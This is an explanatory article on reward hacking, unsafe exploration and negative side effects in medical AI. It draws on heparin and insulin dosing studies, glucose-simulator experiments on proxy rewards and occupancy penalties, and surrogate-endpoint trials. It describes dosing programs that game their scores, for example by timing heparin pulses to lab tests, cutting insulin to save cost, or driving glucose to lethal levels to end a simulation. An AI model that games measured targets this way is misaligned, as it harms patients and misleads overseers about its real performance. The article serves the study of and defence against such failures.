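# Reward hacking, unsafe exploration and negative side effects in medical AI

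## What do reward hacking, unsafe exploration and negative side effects mean in medicine?

Reward hacking, unsafe exploration and negative side effects are three ways a computer program that learns from a score can do harm. A program hacks its reward when it raises the score without achieving what its designers actually wanted. It explores unsafely when it tries actions to learn from them and those actions can cause serious harm. It has negative side effects when it meets its objective in a way that damages something the objective leaves out. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers developed these ideas using imaginary robots and simple computer games. In medicine, the action is a drug dose, a ventilator setting or a piece of advice, and the harm falls on someone who is already ill.

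Reward hacking, unsafe exploration and negative side effects are mainly problems in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns which actions bring the highest total score over time. The method suits treatments that run for hours or months, because the effect of one decision often appears late and the next decision depends on it. Adjusting a heparin infusion at the bedside can illustrate the terms.

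### A heparin infusion as a learning problem

Heparin slows blood clotting, and hospitals give it intravenously to patients who have a dangerous clot or may soon form one. A clot can grow if the dose is too low, and too much heparin causes bleeding. The right dose differs between patients and changes over time, so staff check it with a blood test called the activated partial thromboplastin time (aPTT), which measures how many seconds a sample takes to clot. Nutescu, Burnett and colleagues (2016) describe the usual routine in *Pharmacology of anticoagulants used in the treatment of venous thromboembolism*. Staff test the patient's blood six hours after the infusion starts, then every six hours until two results in a row fall in the target range, and then once a day.

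Nemati, Ghassemi and Clifford (2016), in *Optimal Medication Dosing from Suboptimal Clinical Examples*, recast this routine as reinforcement learning, using the records of 4,470 intensive care patients. The state is what the program knows about the patient at a given hour: here laboratory values, vital signs, age, weight and recent heparin. The action is the dose, which they divided into six levels. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. The reward is a number that tells the program how well things are going, and they computed it from the aPTT in seconds, with 60 to 100 as the target range:

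reward = 2 / (1 + e^(60 − aPTT)) − 2 / (1 + e^(100 − aPTT)) − 1

The formula gives +1 for a reading of 80 seconds, 0 for a reading of 60 or 100, and close to −1 for anything more than about five seconds outside that range. A reading of 110 gets about the same penalty as a reading of 200, although the second patient is in more danger of bleeding. Lin, Stanley and colleagues used the same formula for part of their data in *A Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient Approach to Medication Dosing and Surveillance* (2018). Their program could not recommend an abrupt stop to the infusion, which hospital protocols require after an overdose. They thought the reward might be the cause and suggested a heavier penalty for overdosing patients at risk of bleeding.

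The program maximises the sum of future rewards, with a small discount for delay. Lim, Park and Lee (2024), in *Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies*, used the same reward to learn a policy from 1,911 hospital stays. They applied a discount of 0.99 per hourly step, so a reward a day away still counts for 79% of its full value.

When doctors give heparin, the true reward, the outcome the designers want, is a patient with no new clot and no bleed. That outcome arrives late and has many causes besides the last dose, so designers train on a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for it, such as one based on the aPTT. Nutescu and colleagues advise each hospital to set its own aPTT target range because reagents and instruments differ, so even the target is partly a local convention.

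A program can learn such a policy online, by acting and adjusting to the results of its own choices, or offline, using only records of what clinicians did. Lin and colleagues considered random exploration of doses "not realistic" in real clinics, and *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (2025) gives safety and ethics as the reasons why medical work often relies on fixed historical data.

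A drawback of offline learning is that nobody sees the new policy in action, so its designers have to estimate how it would have done from records made under the clinicians' policy. This is called off-policy evaluation. Lim and colleagues estimated a total reward of 3.48 for their program and −2.47 for the clinicians. The program also chose high doses more often. Because both totals are sums of the aPTT reward, we cannot tell from them whether the higher doses would have prevented clots or caused bleeds. Lim and colleagues list the reliance on aPTT alone as a limitation.

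### From a cleaning robot to a drip

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard definitions of the three failures. The paper is about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour by a system that its designers did not intend. It sorts accidents by where the design went wrong and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

Sometimes the designer has written down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room will probably knock over a vase in its path, which is a negative side effect, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A robot rewarded for detecting no mess can earn that reward by switching off its camera, which is reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues stress that a wrong objective leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data.

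Sometimes the designer knows the right objective but can only rarely check whether the system has met it, because each check takes too much time or effort. The robot could ask everyone in the office whether it has thrown away something of theirs, but it couldn't do so every time it picks up a sweet wrapper. Amodei and colleagues call this scalable oversight. In other cases the objective is right, but the system causes harm while it is learning. For example, a robot that experiments with ways of mopping may push a wet mop into an electrical socket.

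Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) applied this list to medicine in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. Writing for clinical safety staff as well as developers, they imagined a successor to the heparin program that controls the infusion itself and keeps learning.

In Challen and colleagues' example of a negative side effect, the program keeps the aPTT in range by managing the infusion in a way that delays the patient's other medicines, which its objective doesn't include. They don't say how this happens, but a shared drip line or the demands on a nurse's time would be enough to cause the delay. They also describe a ventilator program that keeps a patient's oxygen up in the short term but injures the lungs in the long term.

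For unsafe exploration, they describe a program that gives dangerously large boluses (single fast doses) to test how quickly it can bring the aPTT under control. The US Food and Drug Administration's label for the drug, *Heparin Sodium Injection, USP* (2024), lists 5,000 units as the usual bolus before a continuous infusion in a 68 kg adult. A program that tried 20,000 units would gain information but put the patient at risk of bleeding. Heparin also lasts longer at high doses. Its half-life is normally 30 to 90 minutes but can reach 150, according to Nutescu and colleagues.

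Even crude exploration can be unsafe. Suppose a hypothetical program picks one of six dose levels at random in one hour out of ten. It will give the highest level by chance about once every two and a half days, whatever the patient's condition.

Oversight means something slightly different in medicine. Amodei and colleagues are concerned with the resources needed to evaluate the true objective, whereas Challen and colleagues describe a system that demands more monitoring than anyone can provide. Examples are a heparin program that needs inconveniently frequent and expensive aPTT tests while it learns to treat unfamiliar patients, or an insulin pump whose user must report every detail of every meal. Close monitoring is possible for a short time. In *Evaluation of an adaptive, rule-based dosing algorithm to maintain therapeutic anticoagulation*, nurses initially drew blood every 10 to 15 minutes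 during a heart procedure for a clotting test other than aPTT. At that pace, a patient on a ward would need 96 to 144 samples a day.

This cost makes the heparin version of reward hacking possible. The program learns to give a pulse of heparin immediately before each aPTT test, so the result comes back in range while the hours in between go unmeasured. Heparin's short half-life helps this strategy work. At 60 minutes, it leaves one sixteenth of a dose after four hours.

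A policy can score higher than another while keeping the patient's aPTT in range for less of the day. In an invented example, the laboratory tests the blood at midnight, 6 am, noon and 6 pm. One policy times bursts of heparin so that the aPTT comes into range an hour before each test and falls out of range an hour after, which adds up to 8 hours a day in range. A second policy runs a steady infusion that keeps the patient in range for 20 hours a day, but one test falls in the remaining four hours and reads 50 seconds.

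| One day, invented numbers | Pulse before each test | Steady infusion |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in range | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Proxy reward, summed over the tests | +4 | +2 |
| Hours in range | 8 of 24 | 20 of 24 |

A program that maximises the test score will choose the pulses, which leave the patient with too little protection against clots for two thirds of the day. Nemati and colleagues filled in the missing hours by carrying each reading forward until the next one arrived. This is practical at the bedside, but under the pulse policy it would count four good readings as 24 good hours. *Clinical decision making under uncertainty*, another heparin study, bases its reward on even less, using only the aPTT six hours after dosing begins.

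Ordinary practice provides a partial defence. When staff give heparin as separate injections, the FDA instructs them to test before each one in the early stages of treatment, so the sample reflects the remaining effect of the previous dose. A program that chose its own dosing times could inject before the test instead.

Challen and colleagues also call the pulse strategy "wireheading". Amodei and colleagues use that word more narrowly, for tampering with the reward signal itself, as when a game-playing program alters the sensor that counts the score. The pulse strategy does not tamper with the signal, because the laboratory still measures the blood correctly. The error is in treating four measurements as representative of the whole day. Amodei and colleagues would call this a partially observed goal, which they list as one of several sources of reward hacking.

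### Five kinds of system

Challen and colleagues illustrate these failures with a system that both learns in use and controls the drug. Most medical AI does neither. The mistakes a system can make depend on how it learned and on who, if anyone, checks its output before it reaches the patient.

A fixed predictor makes estimates without choosing an action. *Development and validation of a deep learning model to predict heparin response* (2026) describes one that forecasts the aPTT of critically ill patients and can warn clinicians hours before it leaves the target range. A recommender trained on records proposes a treatment, as the programs of Nemati, Lim and their colleagues do. *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning* (2024) describes a larger example for warfarin, another anticlotting drug, trained on data from 22,502 participants in three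 clinical trials.

A language model generates text, such as an answer to a patient's question. Developers can train it on rewards by scoring its answers, using either people's ratings or an automatic check against a reference answer or rule (a verifiable reward). An online learner keeps updating its policy based on the results of its own choices, whether a nurse or a pump carries them out. A closed-loop controller, such as an insulin pump driven by a glucose sensor, measures the patient and delivers treatment without anyone approving each dose. Some controllers have a fixed policy, while others keep learning and so are also online learners.

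| System | Reward hacking | Unsafe exploration | Negative side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed predictor | No, it chooses no treatment | No | Only through what clinicians do with the forecast |
| Recommender learned from records | Yes | Not in training, though it may propose doses that the records hardly contain | Yes, if clinicians follow it |
| Language model trained on rewards | Yes, in its answers | Not on patients, unless it trains on live conversations | Yes, if someone acts on the answer |
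| Online learner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Closed-loop controller | Yes, if its policy came from maximising a proxy | Only if it goes on learning in use | Yes, with nobody placed to stop a single dose |

The recommender's row needs qualification because a program that learns offline cannot discover by trial that pulses of heparin increase its reward. To learn this, it needs either records in which pulses happened to precede tests or a mistaken estimate of the reward they would bring. It also needs information about when the next test is due. The state used by Lim and colleagues consists of 16 measurements, none of them a clock, so their policy could not directly time a dose to a test. The same group limited mistaken estimates by excluding doses that clinicians would rarely have given in the same state. The hacks available to a system therefore depend on its inputs and permitted actions as much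 as on its reward.

Requiring a clinician's approval does not remove the problem either. Nemati and colleagues' design lets a clinician approve or overrule every dose. Amodei and colleagues thought that systems that only make recommendations have relatively little potential for harm, but this holds only as long as the person checking can recognise a bad recommendation.

### Error, bias and shift

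Medical AI fails far more often through ordinary error, biased data or distribution shift than through these three problems. An ordinary error is a wrong prediction, such as a model forecasting an aPTT of 75 seconds when the laboratory measures 110. A system trained on biased data learns something false about the world. Challen and colleagues retell an old story about an army program that was meant to find armoured vehicles but learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. Distribution shift means that the patients or equipment differ from those in training. Challen and colleagues cite a model of acute kidney injury whose false alarms increased over the years as the condition became less common.

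Amodei and colleagues' remark about unlimited data gives a workable test: whether more and better data would reduce the problem. Such data would reduce all three of these problems. It would not stop the heparin pulses, because a program that understood the drug perfectly would time them better. Nor would it speed up the delayed medicines, because nothing in the reward refers to them. Unsafe exploration meets the test for a different reason, which is that the harm happens while the program is still collecting the data it would need to avoid that harm. *Safety challenges of AI in medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction. It classes bias, poor calibration and failure on new populations as reliability problems, and misspecified objectives and reward hacking as alignment problems, which concern whether a system pursues what people want from it.

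Some cases are hard to classify. Challen and colleagues describe a skin cancer classifier that, unlike the dermatologists it was compared with, did not err on the side of caution when a mole might be malignant. Its training rewarded accuracy without accounting for the harm of missing a cancer. The objective was wrong, but the system was a fixed predictor that did not treat patients, and Challen and colleagues list the problem separately, as "insensitivity to impact". A recommender that exploits a recording error in hospital data is just as hard to classify, since correcting the data would remove the exploit.

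### The judgement of 2019

Challen and colleagues expected problems such as distribution shift and insensitivity to impact to appear first. They classed side effects, reward hacking, unsafe exploration and unscalable oversight as long-term problems, because they thought autonomous systems were far from practical use in medicine. Challen's follow-up that July, *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), observed that the learning systems then gaining FDA approval mainly supported diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* (2026) is still cautious about dosing, and treats reinforcement learning as promising decision support that needs prospective validation before deployment.

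By 2019, these failures had been shown only in artificial settings. Challen and colleagues cited *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which describes a set of miniature test environments. Two learning algorithms maximised the visible reward quite well in these environments but failed the tests of what the designers wanted. Nobody had shown the same with a patient, and Challen and colleagues concluded that the problems were "merely theoretical in medicine".

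That judgement implies both that no medical system had yet failed in these ways and that none yet could. A dosing program that exploits flaws in its reward function on simulated patients would cast doubt on the first claim. Whether the second still holds depends on what hospitals, device makers and chatbot developers have put into use since.

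## How does a dosing algorithm come to hack its reward?

Researchers can detect reward hacking only if they can measure the true reward as well as the proxy. With a simulated patient, they can measure both at every step, and the program's mistakes don't hurt anybody. Several research groups have used simulated patients with type 1 diabetes for this purpose.

### The simulated patient

People with type 1 diabetes cannot produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they take it as a drug. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages health over the years, while too much can push glucose so low that the person falls into a coma or dies. Some people wear a sensor that reads their glucose every five minutes and a pump that delivers insulin, and an algorithm can use the readings to set the pump's dose.

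In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) built the learning environment that later work on reward hacking reuses. It is built around the UVA/Padova simulator, an FDA-approved model of how the body handles glucose and insulin. They used *Simglucose*, a free, research-only version that Xie (2018) published, which has 30 virtual patients: ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults.

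Thirteen numbers describe the state of a virtual patient's body, but the program does not receive them. Every five minutes, or 288 times a day, it chooses the next insulin dose using the last four hours of noisy glucose sensor readings and insulin doses, 48 values of each. Meals vary at random in number, size and timing, and the program receives no meal data, so it has to infer each meal from the rise in glucose that follows.

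Fox and colleagues score every glucose reading b, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), with a published formula for risk. The reward is the risk with a minus sign in front:

risk(b) = 10 × (3.5506 × ((ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932))²

The risk is zero at about 139 mg/dL and rises to 25 at both 70 and 280. A reading of 50 is as bad as a reading of 400, at about 56, because low glucose becomes dangerous much faster than high glucose. (The paper prints the formula with a bracket in a different place and 3.35506 as the first constant. The form above is the one that reproduces the value of 25 that Fox and colleagues give for 70 and 280.)

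### A definition of reward hacking that can be tested

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) tests a formal definition of reward hacking in this environment and four others. It starts from a base policy, the kind of ordinary behaviour that designers have in mind when they write a score. For glucose, the base policy is a program that imitates a standard controller, which sets the dose based on how far glucose is above its target, how far it has strayed over time and how fast it is changing.

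The definition has two parts. First, the proxy must correlate with the true reward across the situations and doses that occur under the base policy. Write P for the proxy reward and R for the true reward at a given step, P̄ and R̄ for their averages under the base policy, and σ for their standard deviations. The correlation is then

r = average of [(P − P̄)/σ_P × (R − R̄)/σ_R], and r must be above zero.

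Second, reward hacking occurs when a program optimises that proxy and ends up with less true reward than the base policy. If J stands for the average reward a policy collects, with later steps discounted, the condition is

J(new policy, R) < J(base policy, R).

The first part excludes scores that nobody would call a proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The second part sets a threshold, without which every imperfect result might count as hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that under an earlier proposal for when a proxy can never be hacked, only proxies equivalent to the true reward up to scaling qualified.

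The heparin pulses fit this definition if the steady infusion is the base policy. Under steady infusions, patients with more tests in range have generally spent more hours in range. Timing the doses to the tests breaks that correlation, and the patient spends less time in range.

However, this definition sets a low threshold when the base policy is bad. A program that does only slightly better does not count as having hacked its reward, even if a far better policy was possible.

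### Training a program to save money

In the glucose experiment, the true reward is the negative of the patient's health risk, so totals closer to zero are better. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the proxy reward as prioritising a lower monetary cost of insulin. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), which reuses the environment, calls it the expected patient cost.

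Laidlaw and colleagues trained some programs on the proxy alone and others on the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the base policy. One kind of penalty compares how likely the two policies are to give each dose in the same situation. Developers of language models commonly use a penalty like this, with a measure of difference called KL divergence. The other kind compares the policies' occupancy, which is the share of time a policy spends in each situation, or in each situation while giving a particular dose. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with each penalty at the best strength found. χ² (chi-squared) is a second measure of difference, which penalizes large departures more heavily than KL divergence does.

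| Policy | True reward, in thousands |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on cost, no restraint | −599.0 |
| Trained on cost, doses kept close (KL) | −73.4 |
| Trained on cost, doses kept close (χ²) | −74.8 |
| Trained on cost, situations kept close (χ²) | −54.7 |
| Trained on cost, situations and doses kept close (χ²) | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

Without restraint, the program produced more than eight times the health risk of the base policy. The cost proxy correlated with health under the base policy, so the case meets both parts of the definition of reward hacking.

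With the best occupancy penalty, a program trained on the same proxy, and never on the health score, closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and a program trained directly on health. The penalties on doses prevented the disaster but did not improve on the base policy. Their results varied by 8,000 to 12,000 units between runs, so their scores of −73.4 and −74.8 are indistinguishable from the base policy's −72.6.

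### Why small changes in dose add up

A program can stay close to the base policy in every dose and still treat the patient very differently, because each dose changes the situation in which the program chooses the next one.

If a patient needs 40 units of insulin a day, which is within the simulator's range of 16 to 60, and the pump spreads them evenly, the base policy would give about 0.14 units every five minutes. A program rewarded for saving money might give 10% less, or 0.125 units. The difference is tiny, and so is the penalty. By the end of the day, the patient is 4 units short and glucose has drifted upwards. The penalty now compares the program's dose with what the base policy would give at this higher glucose level. The program again gives slightly less, and the penalty is again tiny. The penalty never depends on how rarely the base policy would have let glucose rise so far.

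Laidlaw and colleagues plotted two policies with similar distributions of insulin doses. One was slightly more likely to give less insulin, but under that policy the patient's glucose was typically far outside the healthy range.

They also proved that a penalty on actions cannot guarantee an improvement in general, whatever its strength and whichever of a broad family of measures it uses. In their counterexample, a policy can slip from a good state into a bad one and never return, and the proxy rates the bad state higher. Suppose the base policy slips with a probability of 1% per step and a new policy with a probability of 2%. The two policies behave almost identically in the good state, but with a discount of 0.99 per step, the new one spends a third less discounted time there. An occupancy penalty detects this change because it measures the time spent in each state.

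### How much restraint is enough?

For each situation and dose, the occupancy ratio is the share of time under the new policy divided by the share under the base policy. The χ² divergence is the average of this ratio over the new policy's time, minus 1. It is 0 when the two policies have the same occupancy.

In an invented example that records only whether glucose is above a certain level, glucose is above that level 20% of the time under the base policy. A new policy that keeps it there 60% of the time has a divergence of 1 from the base policy, and one that keeps it there all the time has a divergence of 4.

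Laidlaw and colleagues used this measure to derive a lower bound on the change in true reward:

true gain / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain / σ_P − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are relative to the base policy. The bound subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base policy, and the penalty is larger when the proxy correlates weakly with the true reward. The bound is derived by splitting the proxy into a part that correlates with the true reward and a part that doesn't. The uncorrelated part could account for some of the proxy gain, but it can contribute less when the new policy's occupancy is closer to the base policy's.

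Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and a program improves the proxy by one standard deviation. The square root of 1 − 0.8² is 0.6. At a divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. At a divergence of 4, the subtracted term doubles to 1.2, and the bound is (1 − 1.2) / 0.8 = −0.25. The true reward may still have risen, but it may also have fallen by as much as a quarter of a standard deviation.

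Laidlaw and colleagues show that this bound can never guarantee more than √χ² multiplied by (1 − √(1 − r²)) / r, where χ² is the divergence and r is the correlation. The guarantee of 0.5 is therefore the highest possible at a divergence of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If the correlation is 0.4, the maximum falls to 0.21, however well the program does on the proxy.

Liu and colleagues later derived a sharper bound by finding the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation. With the proxy gain g in standard deviations, it is

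true gain / σ_R ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

| Divergence (r = 0.8, proxy gain of 1) | Bound of Laidlaw and colleagues | Bound of Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.50 | +0.80 |
| 2 | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

Both bounds cross zero at the same divergence, about 2.8 in this example. The newer bound therefore guarantees larger gains, but only where the older one already guaranteed a gain.

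Both bounds also require that the new policy never enter a situation the base policy never visits. If it does, the correlation no longer constrains the true reward, which could be arbitrarily bad. For a dosing program, records of ordinary care therefore offer no assurance about glucose levels or doses that ordinary care never produced.

The penalty is also hard to apply, because nobody can calculate the occupancy of a complex policy exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a second neural network to tell the two policies' data apart and use its output to estimate the ratio. In the glucose environment, they checked this estimate against the exact value and found it accurate. Liu and colleagues found that the second network had learned almost nothing in a traffic simulation, and that longer training improved the restraint there but made little difference for glucose.

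Someone also has to choose the strength of the penalty. In theory, the right strength is σ_P × √(1 − r²), but calculating it requires knowing how well the proxy correlates with an outcome that perhaps nobody has measured. Laidlaw and colleagues tried seven strengths of the most successful penalty. The weakest gave a true reward of −164,000 and the strongest −113,300, both worse than the base policy. The result for the strongest is surprising because a strong enough penalty should in principle keep the program at the base policy.

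They reported the strength that gave the best true reward. Liu and colleagues observe that a designer cannot choose the strength this way in practice, because the true reward is unknown during training. The figure of −47,600 therefore shows how well the method can work with a well-chosen setting. A designer who has only the proxy might do much worse.

Liu and colleagues instead train the program against the worst true reward that fits an assumed correlation. They choose the correlation by how the program performs in that worst case, and for glucose they settled on 0.9. Their programs had better worst-case results than those of Laidlaw and colleagues in every environment, as expected from a method that optimises the worst case. They describe their method as competitive with the earlier one on the actual true reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*,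 Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) correct the proxy itself by asking people which of two courses of events they prefer.

### Whose reward is the true one?

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reported experiments on the same simulator two years before Laidlaw and colleagues, but with the proxy and true rewards swapped. Pan and colleagues trained programs to minimise a measure of health risk and treated the patient's expected costs as the true reward. They reasoned that someone with little money may prefer the cheapest treatment plan to the one with the least risk.

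Pan and colleagues varied the size of the neural networks to see what happened as programs became better at maximising the proxy. Larger networks reduced the risk of hypoglycaemia more than smaller ones did, but also gave more insulin. The researchers priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit for hypoglycaemia at $1,350. At those prices, the larger networks' treatment cost more overall, so the researchers recorded the case as misaligned.

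Avoiding one emergency visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units of insulin, more than a hundred days' supply for somebody who uses 40 units a day. A program that gives 5 extra units a day adds $1.60 to the daily bill, so to break even it has to prevent one emergency visit every 844 days (about two years and four months). A patient who already has few such emergencies would lose money on the safer treatment.

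Many doctors would call that patient's treatment a success. Laidlaw and colleagues would too, since a program that lowers health risk at some extra cost does well on the reward they treat as true. Both experiments use the same simulated body, and which program has hacked its reward depends only on which reward the researchers treat as true. Pan and colleagues could reach a different verdict on the same doses if insulin or an emergency visit had a different price.

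Their measure of cost also has a gap. It counts insulin and hospital visits for low glucose, but not the slow damage from high glucose. If the cost proxy of Laidlaw and colleagues has the same gap, withholding insulin lowers both of the counted costs, which would help to explain why their unrestrained program did so badly on health.

Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards across four environments, varying the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of these it fell abruptly once the network reached a certain size. In a traffic simulation, for example, small networks learned to merge cars onto a motorway, while larger ones learned to stop them on the slip road so that the other traffic could keep moving. This raised the average speed, which was the proxy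 reward, but stranded the passengers in the stopped cars.

Of the five, only glucose showed no abrupt change. A developer who tried larger and larger dosing programs and tracked the cost would have seen the problem grow gradually. This is reassuring only for this pair of rewards, because the developer would have to measure the true reward at each size.

In most cases, Pan and colleagues found a clear positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward, even where programs hacked the proxy. The correlation was usually lower for fully trained programs than for those early in training. A high correlation in past data is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is safe to maximise. Designers would also need to know how far the new policy will move from the behaviour that produced the data.

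### Planted flaws and an unplanned one

These experiments show that a dosing program can hack its reward, but they don't estimate how often this would happen. Pan and colleagues deliberately constructed flawed rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted the training settings so that hacking would occur when no penalty was applied, which let them test whether the penalties worked. A company designing an insulin pump would have no reason to train it on cost alone.

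The simulator also allows far more practice than a real patient could. Laidlaw and colleagues trained each glucose program for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps, or about 475 years of treatment at five minutes a step. Fox and colleagues note that the virtual patients never eat something sugary when their glucose drops, as people commonly do to avoid the worst episodes.

Even with unlimited virtual patients, testing can miss rare failures. Fox and colleagues defined a catastrophic failure as glucose below 5 mg/dL. When they tested one type of program on more than 12 years of simulated treatment, they saw none. A larger test of 9,000 ten-day runs produced 20 such failures.

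Fox and colleagues also found a flaw that nobody had planted. Their reward is the negative of a risk, so the program loses points at almost every step. A simulation run ends early if glucose falls below 10 or rises above 1,000 mg/dL, after which the program loses no more points. If a patient's glucose stays at 280 mg/dL indefinitely, the program loses 25 points per step, or 2,500 in total with their discount factor of 0.99. The program can avoid that loss by driving glucose to a lethal level as quickly as possible.

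They noticed the problem and added a penalty of 100,000 points for ending a run this way. On six of the virtual patients, the penalty cut the rate of catastrophic failures from 4.2% to 0.2%. This doesn't prove that the earlier programs had learned to end their runs on purpose, because the penalty would also discourage failures due to unstable training. But the reward did give programs an incentive to end runs early, even though it was carefully designed to promote good health. Designers still have to guard against this incentive. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a newer diabetes simulation for testing safety methods, which includes a penalty that grows with the time remaining so that programs never gain by ending a run early.

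The formula behind this flaw is the same risk score that Liu and colleagues name as the true reward in the cost experiments. It measures the danger of a single glucose reading reasonably well. But summing it over a simulation that stops when the patient dies turns it into a proxy that a program can hack.

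## When does meeting a medical target harm the patient in other ways?

A ventilator program can keep a patient's blood oxygen at the target level and still injure the lungs. This is a negative side effect, and it happens because the program's score leaves out lung injury. A program that maximises its score will give up any amount of an unscored outcome for a slight improvement in a scored one.

The heparin pulses only appeared to meet their target, and more frequent tests would have exposed the problem. The ventilator program, however, really does keep the patient's oxygen high all day. More frequent oxygen tests would only confirm this, so the designers have to measure something else.

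Reward hacking and negative side effects can overlap. If the true reward is survival, a side effect that lowers patients' chance of survival can also meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. The distinction still helps in choosing a remedy, because exploitation of a poorly measured target calls for better measurement, while a side effect calls for a broader objective.

### Oxygen at the expense of the lungs

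A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. Staff can raise the patient's blood oxygen within minutes by adding oxygen to the air, giving larger breaths or keeping more pressure in the lungs between breaths. But large breaths and high pressures can overstretch the lungs, which over days inflames them and eventually makes it harder for oxygen to reach the blood.

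Doctors used to make the same trade-off as Challen and colleagues' imaginary ventilator program. According to *Evidence-Based Mechanical Ventilatory Strategies in ARDS*, they concentrated on raising oxygen saturation (the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen) with large breaths, which overstretched the lungs. *Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional tidal volumes* (2000) describes the trial that changed this practice. Doctors gave patients with acute lung injury breaths of either 12 or 6 millilitres per kilogram of predicted body weight. The researchers stopped the trial after 861 patients because 39.8% of those on large breaths had died, compared with 31.0% of those on small ones, a difference of about one death for every 11 patients.

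The evidence is mixed on whether extra oxygen in the air patients breathe does similar harm. *Hyperoxemia and excess oxygen use in early acute respiratory distress syndrome* found no link with deaths after accounting for how badly injured the lungs were, but an earlier analysis of trial patients did find one. Designers therefore can't be sure how heavily to penalise extra oxygen.

An invented example shows how much the weight on lung injury matters. A program chooses between three breath sizes. Its score is the patient's oxygen saturation minus *w* times the lung injury after five days, where *w* is the weight and injury is rated from 0 to 10.

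| Breath size | Oxygen saturation | Lung injury | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 89% | 1 | 89 | 88 | 86 |
| Medium | 94% | 3 | 94 | 91 | 85 |
| Large | 97% | 8 | 97 | 89 | 73 |

When *w*, the weight on injury, is zero, the program chooses large breaths. It switches to medium breaths once *w* passes 0.6 and to small ones once *w* passes 2.5. Its model of the lungs is equally good in all three cases. The weight is a clinical judgement about how much injury to accept for a point of saturation, and designers who leave injury out of the score in effect set it to zero.

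### Surrogate endpoints

Medicine had this problem long before AI. Doctors often judge a treatment by a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory value or sign that stands in for an outcome patients care about, and a treatment can improve the surrogate while harming the patient in other ways. Some health programmes use a non-biological surrogate, the cost of past care, to stand in for need.

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and these people are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors hoped to prevent such deaths with drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this idea in the late 1980s. Researchers first tried patients on three drugs, and heart recordings showed that the extra beats went away in 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients. Only patients who responded entered the main trial, which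 randomly assigned them to take the drug or a placebo.

The drugs had therefore already met their target in everyone who went on to take them. Even so, two of the three, encainide and flecainide, raised the death rate. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, according to the final count in NEJM Journal Watch. Most of the extra deaths were due to abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. A program trained to minimise extra heartbeats would have recommended both drugs. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), a summary by the American College of Cardiology, concludes that doctors should not use either in such patients, even though both may suppress the extra beats at first.

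The second case involved dosing algorithms. High blood glucose is common in intensive care, and patients who have it die more often. By the 2000s, many professional bodies recommended keeping glucose close to normal, although trials had given conflicting results. *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009) reports the NICE-SUGAR trial, which randomly assigned 6,104 adults in 42 hospitals to two groups. Staff gave insulin to both groups according to treatment algorithms on a website, aiming for blood glucose of 81 to 108 mg/dL in one group and 180 or less in the other.

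| | Tight target | Looser target |
|---|---|---|
| Average glucose, mg/dL | 115 | 144 |
| Insulin, units per day | 50 | 17 |
| Severe low glucose (40 mg/dL or less) | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Died within 90 days | 27.5% | 24.9% |

The tight target led to about one extra death for every 38 patients. The true increase could be much smaller, because the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.02 to 1.28.

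Nobody knows why the tight target did harm. The American College of Cardiology's *Normoglycemia in Intensive Care Evaluation–Survival Using Glucose Algorithm Regulation* (2013) lists low glucose levels, the insulin itself and episodes of severe hypoglycaemia as possible causes. The cause matters for automation because the tight group's average glucose was still above the target range, and a better program could have brought it closer. If the severe episodes caused the deaths, a program that avoided them would make the tight target safer, but if the low average or the insulin was the cause, a better program might do more harm.

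### Predictions that bring about their own outcome

A program that only makes forecasts can have a similar effect. Its developers train it to be accurate, and that objective gives no weight to the patient's survival. If a poor prognosis leads doctors to treat a patient less and the patient then dies, the death makes the forecast look correct. Challen and colleagues give the example of cancer patients who receive palliative care instead of curative treatment because a system predicted they would do badly.

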